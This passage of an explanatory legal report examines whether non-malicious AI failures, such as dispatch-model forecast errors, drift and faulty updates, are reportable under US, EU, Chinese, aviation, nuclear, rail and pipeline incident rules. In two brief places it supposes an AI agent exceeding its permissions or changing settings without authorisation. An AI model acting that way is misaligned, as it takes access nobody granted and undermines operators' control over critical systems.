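| D on day three: operator has traced the outage to the model | Probably | No new report, but probably a correction if it has already filed |

### Can authorised software act without lawful authority?

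The operator installed the dispatch model, connected it to the grid's data and allowed it to decide which power plants run. When the model estimates demand incorrectly, it is still doing what the operator permitted it to do.

In the closest example in CISA's proposal, a contractor working within the terms of its contract unintentionally misconfigures a device and causes an outage. The outage is not reportable, because Congress excluded incidents that someone causes in good faith "in response to a specific request" from the system's owner or operator. The case is much the same when a vendor retrains a utility's model under contract and accidentally makes it worse.

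This exclusion could support an argument for reporting AI errors. If Congress had to exclude well-meant accidents, they must otherwise have counted as cyber incidents. "Without lawful authority" would then describe the result, so the blackout would qualify because nobody authorised it. The exclusion might not help the operator either, since it covers acts by "an entity" in response to a request, and a drifting model is not an entity and its drift is not a response to a request.

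This argument is probably wrong. CISA says another exclusion, for lawful government activity, gives "further clarity" about what "without lawful authority" already means, so an exclusion does not prove that the definition would otherwise have covered the event. Under this argument, every worn-out hard drive that stops a control system would also cause a cyber incident, since nobody authorises a drive to fail. CISA also repeatedly refers to incidents that someone "perpetrated", which would be an unusual way to describe a bad forecast.

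Software that errs within its permissions almost certainly does not act without lawful authority if the operator had the right to grant those permissions. A utility, for example, cannot authorise its software to enter another company's servers. An AI agent that exceeds its permissions is a harder case, because nobody granted the access it used.

### Where the final rule stands

Congress gave CISA until October 2025 to finish the rule. That August, Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported a new target of May 2026, which CISA also missed. The agency held town halls in June 2026, where several participants warned that the definition of a reportable incident would flood it with low-value reports. Fein and colleagues note that CISA repeatedly asked for specific wording and objective criteria but did not commit to any change. They expect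 the requirements to stay largely the same.

The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The review can take up to 90 days, which would be until the end of December. The National Cyber Director has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network, 2026, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*). But the government has not released the text, and the law firm Wiley wrote in an October post, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, that it is unclear how much CISA changed.

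The phrase "without lawful authority" is the most important part of the proposal for benign AI failures. It is also the least likely to change, because Congress wrote it into the statute and CISA cannot drop it. CISA could still revise its guidance on reasonable belief, which would affect version D, or reword "regardless of cause" to prevent misreading.

Mascellino writes that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, although CISA already receives some reports from the grid under NERC's standard. Other companies can report voluntarily, on a form that CISA revised in November. The new version includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a framework for classifying adversaries' behaviour, to describe what happened. An operator could use the form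 to report a failed model, but these questions would not help to describe the failure.

### How Singapore and the SEC treat accidents

Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018 has a cause test worded almost the same as CIRCIA's. It defines a cybersecurity incident as "an act or activity carried out without lawful authority" on or through a computer that harms or endangers cybersecurity. This wording leaves even less room for a malfunction than CIRCIA's, because an "act or activity" suggests that somebody did something, while an "occurrence", the word CIRCIA uses, could in principle just happen.

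The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines a cybersecurity incident much as CIRCIA does, but interprets the definition differently. It requires public companies to tell investors about material incidents. Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* quotes its definition, "an unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information on them. In a passage reproduced by Casey, in *SEC Disclosure Rule Covers Accidental Data Loss*, the SEC explains that in general "an accidental occurrence is an unauthorized occurrence", even without confirmed malicious activity. It gives the example of a company that accidentally exposes its customers' data, allowing unauthorised access.

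The difference probably arises because the SEC protects investors, who can lose money whether an attacker or an employee exposed the data, while CISA wants to warn other companies about attackers. The SEC's interpretation does not bind CISA, but it shows that a regulator can read "unauthorised" as describing the outcome rather than anyone's conduct.

A faulty AI update that crashes a server could therefore count under the SEC's definition. Hunton adds that "jeopardizes" ordinarily means exposing a system to danger, so some near misses might count as well. Whether a wrong forecast counts is as doubtful here as under CIRCIA. The company must also decide whether the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A 20-minute outage of 400 MW probably would not be material for a large listed utility.

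## European and other cyber rules that count failures of any cause

The EU's main cybersecurity law for critical infrastructure can require an operator to report a failure whatever its cause, even if nobody attacked the operator. The law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), is known as NIS2. It covers medium-sized and large companies in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, plus some smaller ones whose failure would be especially serious. Each member state writes the directive into its own law and may set stricter rules.

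A benign AI failure may still fall outside NIS2, because an event counts only if it compromises certain properties of data or digital services. It is doubtful whether a model that runs normally but gives a wrong answer does so.

### From incident to final report

NIS2 defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of services that network and information systems offer. (Authenticity roughly means that data come from where they appear to.) The definition has no equivalent of CIRCIA's "without lawful authority", so a flood, a typing mistake or a failed disk can cause an incident, as well as a hacker.

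The directive also requires companies to take an all-hazards approach to protecting their systems. Recital 79, part of the law's explanatory introduction, lists "system failures, human error, malicious acts or natural phenomena". The recital is about preventing incidents rather than reporting them, but both duties use the same definition of an incident. That definition probably includes incidents caused by system failures, since requiring companies to guard against them would otherwise make little sense.

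A company must report an incident only if it is significant. Under Article 23(3), an incident is significant if it has caused, or is "capable of causing", severe operational disruption or financial loss for the company, or considerable damage to others. An event can therefore be reportable before it has harmed anyone. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *NIS2 Notification Guide* (2025) gives the example of an intruder who gets into a network to disrupt it later.

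The company then files three reports with the national incident response team or another authority:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the significant incident
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, with a first assessment of severity
- a final report within a month of that notification, including the likely root cause

If the incident is still going on after that month, the company files a progress report, then a final report within a month of the incident's end. This is a much more realistic timetable for diagnosing an AI model than the 72 hours the US Department of Energy allows.

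The early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act. A company can therefore file one without suspecting malice. Belgium's online form requires an answer to this question but accepts "Uncertain", which suits an operator in version D. Other parts of the form fit attacks better than malfunctions. A company must state whether multi-factor authentication was in place, and it has only 500 characters, or about 80 words, to explain the cause.

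National authorities pass incident information on to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *Incident Reporting with CIRAS V2 Manual* includes a set of questions for incidents whose root cause was a system failure or malfunction, so the agency expects such reports. For a near miss, the authorities fill in a shorter form without the page on root causes, which would make it hard for ENISA to count near misses caused by software.

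### Does a wrong answer compromise integrity?

Suppose the dispatch model in version A received correct temperatures and ran without interruption but underestimated demand. Its forecast was available, came from the right source and stayed confidential. If the error compromised anything, it was the forecast's integrity, a term NIS2 does not define. Neither the Belgian guide nor ENISA's manual discusses the outputs of AI models, so an operator has to reason by analogy.

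The best argument for counting a wrong answer as an incident is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024). It specifies when an incident is significant at certain digital companies, including providers of the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Advisera's *Article 5* reproduces the text for DNS providers, which covers incidents that compromise the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of their data. The rule makes an exception where the data for fewer than 1,000 domain names, making up no more than 1% of the provider's total, "are not correct because of misconfiguration". A provider that manages 50,000 names and gets 600 wrong is above 1%, so it has to report.

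This exception has a size limit, which would make no sense unless larger misconfigurations counted. It therefore does more than clarify the rule, which is all that some of CIRCIA's exclusions seem to do. Data that are wrong because of an honest mistake must then compromise one of the three properties, most plausibly integrity. Integrity therefore seems to include correctness, at least for DNS providers.

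Recital 79 supports the same reading because it refers to the ISO/IEC 27000 series of security standards, whose vocabulary defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". This is wider than the NIST definition that CISA uses. A forecast that is 10 GW too low is inaccurate even though nobody modified it. NIS2 protects the integrity of services as well as data, and a forecasting service that returns bad forecasts arguably lacks integrity even if the computer stores every number exactly as the model produced it.

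The main argument against counting an inaccurate prediction as an incident is that a prediction is different from a record. A DNS record has a correct value that the provider could have looked up, but tomorrow's electricity demand has no correct value yet, and every forecast of it is off by some amount. If inaccuracy were enough, a grid operator would have an incident every day and would have to report them all if there were no significance test. It would also be odd to call a human planner's poor estimate a cybersecurity incident when the computer it was typed into works perfectly.

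EU financial rules also use a narrower meaning of integrity. The Commission's 2024 criteria for classifying incidents at banks describe a loss of integrity as an unauthorised modification that makes data inaccurate or incomplete. These criteria don't apply to grid operators, but they show that EU rules don't always equate integrity with accuracy.

The Belgian guide could support either side. Its examples include information that has become unreliable and a system that "performs tasks it is not supposed to perform", which would describe some AI failures well. But it lists these examples under suspected malicious events. Where nobody suspects malice, its examples of severe operational disruption all concern availability. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium warns that the examples are not exhaustive, so an integrity failure without suspected malice could still be reportable, even though no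 example covers it.

Whether an AI failure compromises integrity probably depends on how the AI failed. If a technician installs a sensor with a different bias voltage, the system records wrong temperatures even though correct ones exist. This probably compromises integrity, because it closely resembles the misconfigured DNS record. A faulty update that mixes up two units and sends power plants the wrong instructions probably does too. An AI agent that changes settings without permission compromises integrity even in the narrow sense of unauthorised changes to data.

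The hardest case to classify is a model that receives correct inputs but handles unfamiliar weather badly. This failure probably does not compromise integrity, though a regulator that wanted it reported could defend the opposite view.

If that is right, the cause of a failure still matters under NIS2, even though the directive has no cause test. NIS2 could treat two blackouts of the same size differently because bad input data caused one and a poor prediction from good data caused the other.

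There is also a fairly weak argument that the blackout itself is a loss of availability. NIS2 protects the availability of services that information systems offer, and electricity reaches homes through wires. The Belgian guide is less clear. It measures a loss of availability by how many customers cannot use the company's service, and it names electricity distribution as such a service. But it still describes the event as one that compromises the availability of data, and in version A the data were available the whole time.

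### Different thresholds for different companies

The Commission's regulation sets numerical thresholds only for digital businesses, such as cloud providers, data centres, search engines and companies that manage other companies' IT. Operators of power grids, water systems and railways rely on national law and guidance. The Belgian figures below show how one country has made the directive's general wording specific. The regulation's figures are taken from a summary by the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium.

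| | Commission regulation (digital providers) | Belgian guide (most other sectors) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct financial loss | More than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower | More than €250,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower |
| Loss of service | Cloud services: complete outage for more than 30 minutes, or limited availability for more than 5% of EU users (or 1 million, if fewer) for more than an hour | At least 20% of users without access for at least an hour |
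| Integrity failure without suspected malice | Cloud services: more than 5% of EU users (or 1 million, if fewer) | No figure |
| Repeated incidents | Same apparent root cause, at least twice in six months, combined loss above the financial threshold | Same approach, with the Belgian financial threshold |

The cloud thresholds could require a vendor that hosts a utility's dispatch model to report a failure even if the utility's own outage was too small to report. Suppose ten utilities of equal size use the vendor's service and a bad update corrupts the data of one. The update has affected 10% of users, so the vendor would have to report it if the vendor counts as a cloud provider.

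The rule on repeated incidents suits AI failures well because a model tends to repeat a mistake when the same conditions return. If a model's errors cost a Belgian utility €150,000 in December and €120,000 in February, neither loss reaches the threshold, but the €270,000 total does. The utility would have to report the errors as one significant incident, provided each counts as an incident on its own.

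National differences may shrink under amendments that the Commission proposed in January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden* reports that the amendments would introduce some "maximum harmonization", which would limit how far countries can go beyond the EU rules. The law firm adds that some countries had still not put the original directive into national law, although the deadline was October 2024.

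The member states, the Commission and ENISA also agreed on common reporting templates in May 2026, which the Commission plans to make mandatory (European Commission, *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting*, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the templates standardise what companies write, but companies still have to file through separate national portals. The templates do not settle what integrity means either, since a form cannot change the directive's definition.

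### The four versions in Europe

The table below shows how NIS2 would apply to the cold spell under each meaning of integrity. It assumes that the model received correct inputs, except in version D, where the operator does not yet know whether it did.

| Version | If integrity means no unauthorised change | If integrity includes accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A: 400 MW lost for 20 minutes, known model error | Probably not an incident | An incident, reportable if severe enough |
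| B: human overrides the model in time | Probably neither an incident nor a near miss | An incident, reportable if it was capable of causing severe disruption |
| C: weeks of drift erode reserves | Probably not an incident | An incident, reportable if the eroded reserves could have led to severe disruption |
| D: same outage as A, cause unknown | Reportable if the operator is reasonably certain that data were compromised and the effects are severe enough | Treated as A, with malice marked "Uncertain" |

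Version A might fall below the threshold even under the broad meaning. It lasts 20 minutes, and the Belgian example of lost availability requires an hour. Losing 400 MW for 20 minutes means about 133 megawatt-hours of unsold electricity, worth about €13,000 at €100 per megawatt-hour. Compensation and overtime would add to the operator's loss, but the total would have to be almost twenty times larger to reach €250,000.

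Customers lose much more, about €1.3 million if each missing megawatt-hour costs them €10,000 in stopped machines and spoiled goods. NIS2 also counts considerable damage to others. An operator could reasonably conclude that the incident qualifies under NIS2 or that it doesn't, whereas the US form uses fixed thresholds of 300 MW and 15 minutes.

The choice of meaning for "integrity" has the largest effect in version B, where a human overrides the wrong forecast and prevents the blackout. NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised one of the protected properties but did not, and companies may report near misses voluntarily. If a wrong forecast compromises integrity, it has already done so by the time the human intervenes, so the event is a full incident and the operator may have to report it. If a wrong forecast does not compromise integrity, the event does not even meet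 the definition of a near miss.

Drift is similar. NIS2 suits version C better than the Department of Energy's form does, because NIS2 includes the phrase "capable of causing" and the form has no criterion for eroded reserves. But the deadlines start only when the operator becomes aware of the incident, so it has to discover the drift first.

Under version D of the Belgian guide, an operator is aware of a significant incident once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that one has occurred. It does not need to be certain that the cause was malicious. If integrity is read narrowly, however, it does need to be reasonably certain that something compromised its data or systems, and its engineers may still be investigating that. Under NIS2, reporting does not by itself increase an operator's liability, so a cautious operator has little reason to wait.

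### Failures that are not cyber incidents

The EU passed a companion law to NIS2 on the same day. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), or Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive, deals with "all hazards, whether natural or man-made, accidental or intentional". It defines an incident as an event that significantly disrupts an essential service or could do so. The definition does not mention data or integrity, so a blackout counts whether the cause was a storm, a strike or a poor forecast.

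Operators must send a first notice within 24 hours, unless they are unable to, and a detailed report within a month where relevant. They judge how significant a disruption is by the number and share of users affected, how long it lasts and the area it covers. A 20-minute outage might not count as significant. Versions B and C could, because the directive includes potential disruption, but a regulator would have to decide how close the grid must have come to a blackout.

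The CER Directive is therefore the rule most likely to require reporting of a model error that NIS2 does not cover. However, it applies only to operators that a government has identified as critical, and their duty to report starts ten months after the government notifies them. Governments had until July 2026 to identify these operators, so for some the duty will not begin until 2027.

The other limitation is that the CER Directive excludes matters that NIS2 covers. If a bad forecast is not a NIS2 incident, the natural conclusion is that the CER Directive covers it instead. But a regulator could read "matters" as subjects rather than events, and decide that the reliability of a company's software belongs to NIS2 even when a particular failure falls outside the definition of an incident. Neither directive would then require a report. The first reading is better, since the CER Directive excludes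 cyber matters on the grounds that NIS2 deals with them "sufficiently". There is little sign that the exclusion was drafted with AI models in mind.

An operator may not have to pick the right law when it reports a failure. When a critical entity reports an incident or near miss under NIS2, the cyber authority must pass the information to the authority responsible for the CER Directive. The Commission has also proposed a single portal for reports under several laws, including both directives. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the member states prefer one entry point per country, and in October they were waiting for the European Parliament to agree on its position. Either arrangement would help an operator that knows its model failed but not which law applies.

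The outage might still be recorded even if these directives don't require anyone to report it. European transmission operators classify grid disturbances on a common severity scale through their association, ENTSO-E, and the EU AI Act has a separate reporting duty for some AI systems.

Digital infrastructure companies do not have to report under the CER Directive, because its drafters considered the NIS2 duties at least equivalent. The exemption probably leaves a smaller gap than it would for a power company, because these companies sell digital services. If an AI model routes traffic badly and an internet service slows severely, the slowdown reduces availability, so nobody has to decide whether the model's answer lacked integrity.

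### What DORA adds for banks

Banks and most other financial companies report under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025. DORA replaces NIS2 reporting for these companies, so a power company cannot fall back on it.

DORA's definition of an incident does not depend on the cause. It covers an unplanned event that compromises the security of a company's network and information systems and harms either the protected properties of data or "the services provided by the financial entity". DORA is a little wider than NIS2 because it counts harm to a bank's ordinary business. But the event must still compromise the security of the systems, so a version of the integrity question remains.

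Suppose a bank retrains its fraud-detection model and the new version wrongly blocks card payments for 15% of customers for three hours. The event would exceed two of the bank's main thresholds, which are 10% of a service's clients and two hours of downtime for a critical service. Exceeding both is generally enough to make an event a major incident if it also affects a critical service. The bank would have to notify its regulator within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Arguing that the model was merely too strict and that the systems remained secure would probably not convince a regulator, because customers could not pay.

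DORA also covers recurring incidents that are minor individually but together meet the conditions for a major one, according to the rules on its reporting forms, which Glama reproduces. A fraud model that blocks the same kind of genuine payment every month could become reportable this way.

### China and US banks

China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025, define an incident to include harm from causes such as human factors, attacks, vulnerabilities, software or hardware defects and failures, and force majeure. The harm can be to networks, information systems, or the data and business applications in them. A dispatch model is a business application in the ordinary sense, so an operator would find it harder than in Europe to argue that a wrong output harmed nothing the rules protect. Operators must report serious incidents that affect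 critical information infrastructure within an hour.

The United States also has a cyber rule that covers incidents of any cause, but it applies only to banks and their service providers. The federal banking regulators adopted it in 2021, and banks have had to comply since May 2022. It covers an occurrence that causes "actual harm" to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data. A bank must tell its regulator within 36 hours of determining that such an incident has materially disrupted its business or is reasonably likely to do so.

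The regulators' examples include a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages for customers and staff. A faulty AI update with the same effect would therefore count, although it would not under CISA's proposal for CIRCIA. As in Europe, it is less clear whether the rule covers a model that keeps running but makes bad credit decisions, because the rule requires harm to a system or its data and a bad decision may harm neither.

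## Safety reporting in aviation, nuclear power, rail and pipelines

Airlines, reactor operators, railways and pipeline companies report to safety regulators as well as to cybersecurity authorities. Most of the safety reporting duties apply whatever caused the event, so whether a company must report an AI failure that no attacker caused usually depends on whether the failure is serious enough, and rarely on what "integrity" or "lawful authority" means.

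Aviation regulators collect reports of faults and near misses as well as accidents, and the US nuclear regulator collects reports of many faults and near misses too. The US rail regulator counts failures of one automatic safety system, but its other reports mainly cover injuries and damage. Pipeline regulators usually learn of a failure only after it has caused a leak, fire or injury.

### Aviation

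The EU's Regulation 376/2014 defines an occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if nobody corrects it. The definition covers events with any cause, whether or not they result in harm. If an occurrence may pose a significant risk, pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and certain other staff must report it within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Their organisation then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. People can report less serious occurrences voluntarily.

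A companion regulation from 2015 lists the occurrences that staff must report. In air traffic control, these include failures of flight data processing systems, such as the UK failure of 2023, and significantly incorrect or misleading information from a support service. For airlines, they include the use of incorrect data in navigation or performance calculations that could have endangered the aircraft. These entries fit a wrong AI output much better than the NIS2 definition does, because they depend on whether the information was correct, not on whether anything compromised it.

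If the organisation finds a safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days of the report and, in principle, final results within three months. That is a reasonable amount of time to diagnose a model. The regulation also limits an employer's power to punish staff for honest mistakes they report. This protection matters most for near misses, because often only the people who made or caught the mistake know about it.

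Aviation's newer security duty comes from the EU's information security rules for aviation, known as Part-IS, which began to apply in October 2025 and have covered most airlines and air traffic providers since February 2026. An organisation must report any information security incident or vulnerability that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, and must submit a full report within 72 hours. Part-IS defines information security by the same four properties as NIS2, so it leaves the same doubt about whether an AI system's wrong answer counts as a security incident. That matters less in aviation because the organisation must file a safety report either way.

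Suppose an airline's AI load planner underestimates an aircraft's weight by three tonnes, the crew uses that figure to calculate the takeoff speed, and the captain notices the error before departure. In the EU, the crew would have to report the error if it could have endangered the aircraft. The airline would probably not have to file a Part-IS report unless something had corrupted the planner's data.

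The United States has no single equivalent of Regulation 376/2014. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a flight control failure or the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays. Airlines also report specified mechanical faults to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The load planner's error is on neither list if the captain catches it, so the main routes for reporting it would be the airline's internal safety programme and a confidential, voluntary system that NASA runs for the FAA. Reporting the same near miss could therefore be mandatory in the EU but optional in the United States.

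The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires US airlines and airports to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA within 24 hours. The FAA has no close counterpart to Part-IS. In 2024 it proposed security rules for aircraft design, but these concern "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", so they exclude failures that no attacker caused.

### What a US reactor operator must report by telephone

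The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has separate lists of safety events and cyber events that a nuclear power plant must report within hours. The table gives the main entries from *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72) and *Cyber security event notifications* (10 CFR 73.77), as they stood in July 2026 in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

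| Event | Deadline | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| The plant declares an emergency | 1 hour | No |
| The protection system shuts down a running reactor, outside a planned sequence | 4 hours | No |
| The plant starts a shutdown that its operating limits require | 4 hours | No |
| The plant is in an unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety | 8 hours | No |
| Something could have prevented a safety function, such as removing residual heat | 8 hours | No |
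| The plant loses much of its ability to assess an emergency, such as a significant portion of control-room indications | 8 hours | No |
| A cyberattack harmed safety, security or emergency functions | 1 hour | Yes |
| A cyberattack could have harmed those functions | 4 hours | Yes |
| Someone with access to the plant's systems started an actual or suspected cyberattack | 4 hours | Yes, at least a suspected one |
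| Someone's behaviour suggests planning for a cyberattack | 8 hours | Yes, at least a possible one |

An AI system's failure can be reportable even if the system is not part of the reactor's safety equipment. For example, if a model that adjusts the turbine made a bad change and the reactor's protection system shut the reactor down in response, the plant would have to call the NRC within four hours.

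The entry for events that "could have prevented" a safety function is the most useful for near misses. Suppose the model in an AI maintenance scheduler drifts, and the tool keeps postponing work needed by both of a reactor's backup cooling pumps. Engineers then discover that neither pump would have started. The plant has eight hours to tell the NRC, even though the reactor never needed the pumps and nobody was hurt. If one pump had still worked, the plant would probably not have to report the failure, because the rule exempts individual component failures when working backup equipment was available in the same system.

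A nuclear plant operator does not need to understand a failure before reporting it by phone. While the event continues, the operator must also immediately report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". Few other reporting rules address unexplained behaviour so directly.

Plants licensed under Part 53, a newer set of rules for advanced reactors, must also make one-, four- and eight-hour reports, according to eCFR.

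### The written report and drifting models

A telephone call notifies the NRC quickly but includes little explanation. The plant must give a fuller account in a written report within 60 days of discovery, under eCFR's *Licensee event report system* (10 CFR 50.73). The plant must describe what happened, the cause of each failure if known, how it discovered the failure, and what it will do to prevent another. It must also mention any similar events it knows of at the same plant.

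Slow failures are easier to handle under this rule than under most others because the deadline runs from discovery and the duty covers events up to three years old. A plant that found in June that a model had been wrong since the previous autumn could still have to file a report if the error had led to one of the listed events.

The rule also covers a single cause that makes equipment inoperable in several places, such as two independent sets in a system that removes residual heat. The two neglected pumps fit this description, as would a bad software update that reached both sides of a backup system at once. Engineers install duplicate equipment on the assumption that the two sets will not fail together, and a shared model can undermine that assumption even when no equipment is broken.

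A related provision requires plants to report a single cause that could have prevented a safety function in two or more different systems. It has two exceptions that could matter for AI. The first, for "normal and expected wear or degradation", seems to describe ageing equipment. A plant might argue that it also covers model drift, since engineers know that models lose accuracy, but a plant that expected drift should have been checking for it. The second exception, for a shared dependency that is a natural consequence of the approved design, gives the plant a stronger argument. If the NRC had approved a design in which one model served several systems, the plant might not have to report the model's failure under this provision, although other provisions could still apply.

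### Cyber notifications that no plant has made

Under the cyber rule, almost all the events that a plant must report to the NRC by telephone involve an actual, suspected or planned cyberattack. The exception applies when a plant notifies another government agency of an event related to its cybersecurity programme. The plant must then call the NRC within four hours, even if no other reporting criterion applies. A plant that reported a puzzling malfunction to CISA could therefore have to call the NRC as well.

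Plants must also use their own corrective action systems to record weaknesses and failures in their cybersecurity programmes within 24 hours of discovering them. If a faulty AI update stopped an intrusion detector from working, the plant would have to make at least this internal record. NRC inspectors might read it later, but nobody would have to send it to other plants using the same detector.

In a proposed rule on nuclear security, NRC (2026) disclosed that no plant has ever submitted a notification under these provisions, which date from 2015. Plants have used the safety and physical security channels instead. They may still have had cyber events, because the rule waives separate notices for events that a plant must also report on the safety side. The lack of notifications suggests that a reporting category that requires an attacker adds little when another category already covers the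 same damage.

The NRC now proposes to drop the separate cyber notices. A plant would report a cyber event under the safety rules if it affected a safety function, and under the physical security rules if it affected a security function. The agency would then withdraw its guide to the current system, *Cybersecurity Event Notifications*. The change would improve reporting of AI malfunctions whose cause is unknown. An operator who saw that a cooling system had failed could choose the reporting channel on that basis, without first working out whether anyone had attacked it.

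### The NRC may narrow its near-miss reporting

The proposed merger would make the safety notices more important, but the NRC has been considering cutting them. *Proposed Rule* (Furstenau, 2024), a paper from NRC staff to the agency's commissioners, recommended dropping six of the telephone notices. One was for events that could have prevented a safety function, so plants would no longer have to call about the two neglected pumps. Another was for a major loss of emergency assessment capability. The written 60-day report would remain.

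The staff argued that these events matter little to safety, need no prompt response, or reach the NRC anyway through its inspectors and the written reports. They estimated a net benefit of about $3.7 million over the lifetime of the rule, at a 7% discount rate. They also acknowledged that both the public and NRC headquarters would learn of some events later without the telephone notices, which the NRC normally posts on its public website by the next business day.

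One staff member formally objected that the change conflicted with the NRC's principle of openness, would shift work to the inspectors stationed at plants, and did not fully consider new reactor designs. Another view within the staff was that the NRC should keep the notice for safety functions but allow more than eight hours to give it.

For AI failures, that compromise looks better than dropping the notice. A worn pump mostly affects the plant it is in, so a report two months later is often soon enough. But a model that several plants use may be wrong at all of them, and two months is a long time to keep using it. Allowing an extra day or two for the first notice would do little harm and might give engineers time to identify the model as the cause.

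The commissioners' current plans are broadly similar, though the details may differ. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that a broader NRC proposal in September 2026 would update the reporting of nonemergency events and clarify the reporting of defects. The article does not list which notices the NRC would remove. If the agency finishes the security rule as proposed and adopts the staff's 2024 list, it will move cyber near misses to the safety channel and then remove the prompt notice that best fits them.

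The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists January 12, 2027 as the expected date for the final security rule and March 31, 2027 for what appears to be the September proposal.

### Rail

US railways must report accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happen. The duty covers collisions at level crossings, deaths and most injuries beyond first aid, and train accidents that cause damage above a threshold the FRA adjusts ($12,000 in 2024). The most serious accidents also require an immediate telephone call. These requirements apply whether or not an attacker was involved, but nearly all of them apply only when harm has occurred.

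Suppose a railway uses cameras and an AI model to inspect its track, and the model misses a cracked rail. If a train derails and causes $500,000 of damage, the railway must report the accident. If a human inspector finds the crack the next morning, the accident rules don't require a report, even though the model made the same mistake. The workers involved could report the mistake to a confidential close-call programme if their railway takes part in one, but participation is voluntary.

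The rules are stricter for positive train control (PTC), which automatically stops a train before certain collisions, derailments caused by speeding and other dangerous movements. As of 2025, the FRA requires railways that operate PTC on their tracks to report twice a year how many times the system failed to start, cut out during a journey or malfunctioned, and how many times it intervened as intended. A malfunction is any failure to perform the functions that the law or the railway's own safety plan requires. The FRA can therefore compare failures with successes, which it could not do with accident records alone.

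If a PTC supplier used machine learning to estimate braking distances, and a train stopped 100 metres too late on an empty track, the railway would probably have to count this as a malfunction. It might also have to file a separate report within 15 days, which US signal rules require when a failure creates a hazardous condition for trains. The twice-yearly figures are mainly counts, so they would probably not show that a model caused the malfunction.

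PTC rules also require a railway's safety plan to include arrangements for suppliers to tell the railway immediately about safety-critical software upgrades, patches and revisions, and the reasons for them, whether or not it has had a failure. NERC's baseline checks for the grid include no similar arrangement for when a vendor replaces a model overnight. However, the railway arrangement covers a retrained model only if the supplier treats it as a software revision.

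TSA directives also require higher-risk railways to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA within 24 hours, and define those incidents much as TSA does for pipelines.

### Pipelines

The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) sets different reporting thresholds for liquids and gas, and the difference can determine whether a slow leak is reported. Operators of pipelines carrying oil or other hazardous liquids generally have to report a release of 5 gallons (19 litres) or more, though the limit is higher for some small spills during maintenance. Natural gas operators must report a leak that hurts nobody if it releases at least 3 million cubic feet of gas or if property damage reaches a threshold that PHMSA set at $122,000 in 2021 and has since adjusted for inflation. Both liquid and gas operators must also report deaths and injuries that require a hospital stay, and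 gas operators must report other events they judge significant.

Pipeline operators must report serious releases by phone within an hour of confirmed discovery, and written reports are due within 30 days. An AI leak detector that misses a leak delays both reports, because the operator doesn't yet know about the leak.

Suppose a model that compares the flow into and out of an oil pipeline classifies a loss of two barrels a day as measurement noise. The leak passes the 5-gallon reporting threshold within two hours, so if a farmer finds it after 60 days, the operator must report the loss of about 5,000 gallons. If a similar model misses a gas leak of 20,000 cubic feet a day, the leak takes 150 days to reach the threshold of 3 million cubic feet. An operator that repairs it after 100 days has lost 2 million cubic feet and may not have to report it to PHMSA as an incident.

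PHMSA requires operators to report some dangerous conditions before they become accidents. The operator of a liquid pipeline must report a malfunction or operating error that raises the pressure above 110% of the permitted maximum, within five working days of determining that the condition exists and no later than ten working days after discovering it. This rule could cover a pressure rise caused by an AI controller closing the wrong valve. The reporting requirement has several exceptions, including one for many problems that the operator repairs before the deadline. None of the reportable conditions covers a leak detector that has become inaccurate.

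### How TSA treats a cause under investigation

TSA first required operators of critical pipelines to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA in May 2021, in a security directive issued after the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. Operators originally had 12 hours to report, and TSA extended the deadline to 24 hours in 2022. In November 2024, TSA proposed a regulation that would make the requirement permanent.

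TSA's definition of an incident starts much like CIRCIA's, with an event that "without lawful authority" harms or is reasonably likely to harm computer systems or the infrastructure they control. It also expressly includes an event that the operator is investigating as a possible cybersecurity incident, before anyone has determined whether the cause was malicious, suspicious or benign.

This addition solves part of the problem in version D of the cold-spell example. CISA's proposal for CIRCIA requires the operator to have a reasonable belief that someone may have acted unlawfully, while TSA's directive only requires that the operator be investigating that possibility. If the leak detector's readings suddenly changed and the security team began to check for tampering, the operator would have to report the event within 24 hours, provided it had disrupted operations or could do so. The operator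 could not wait to find out whether a technician's mistake was the cause.

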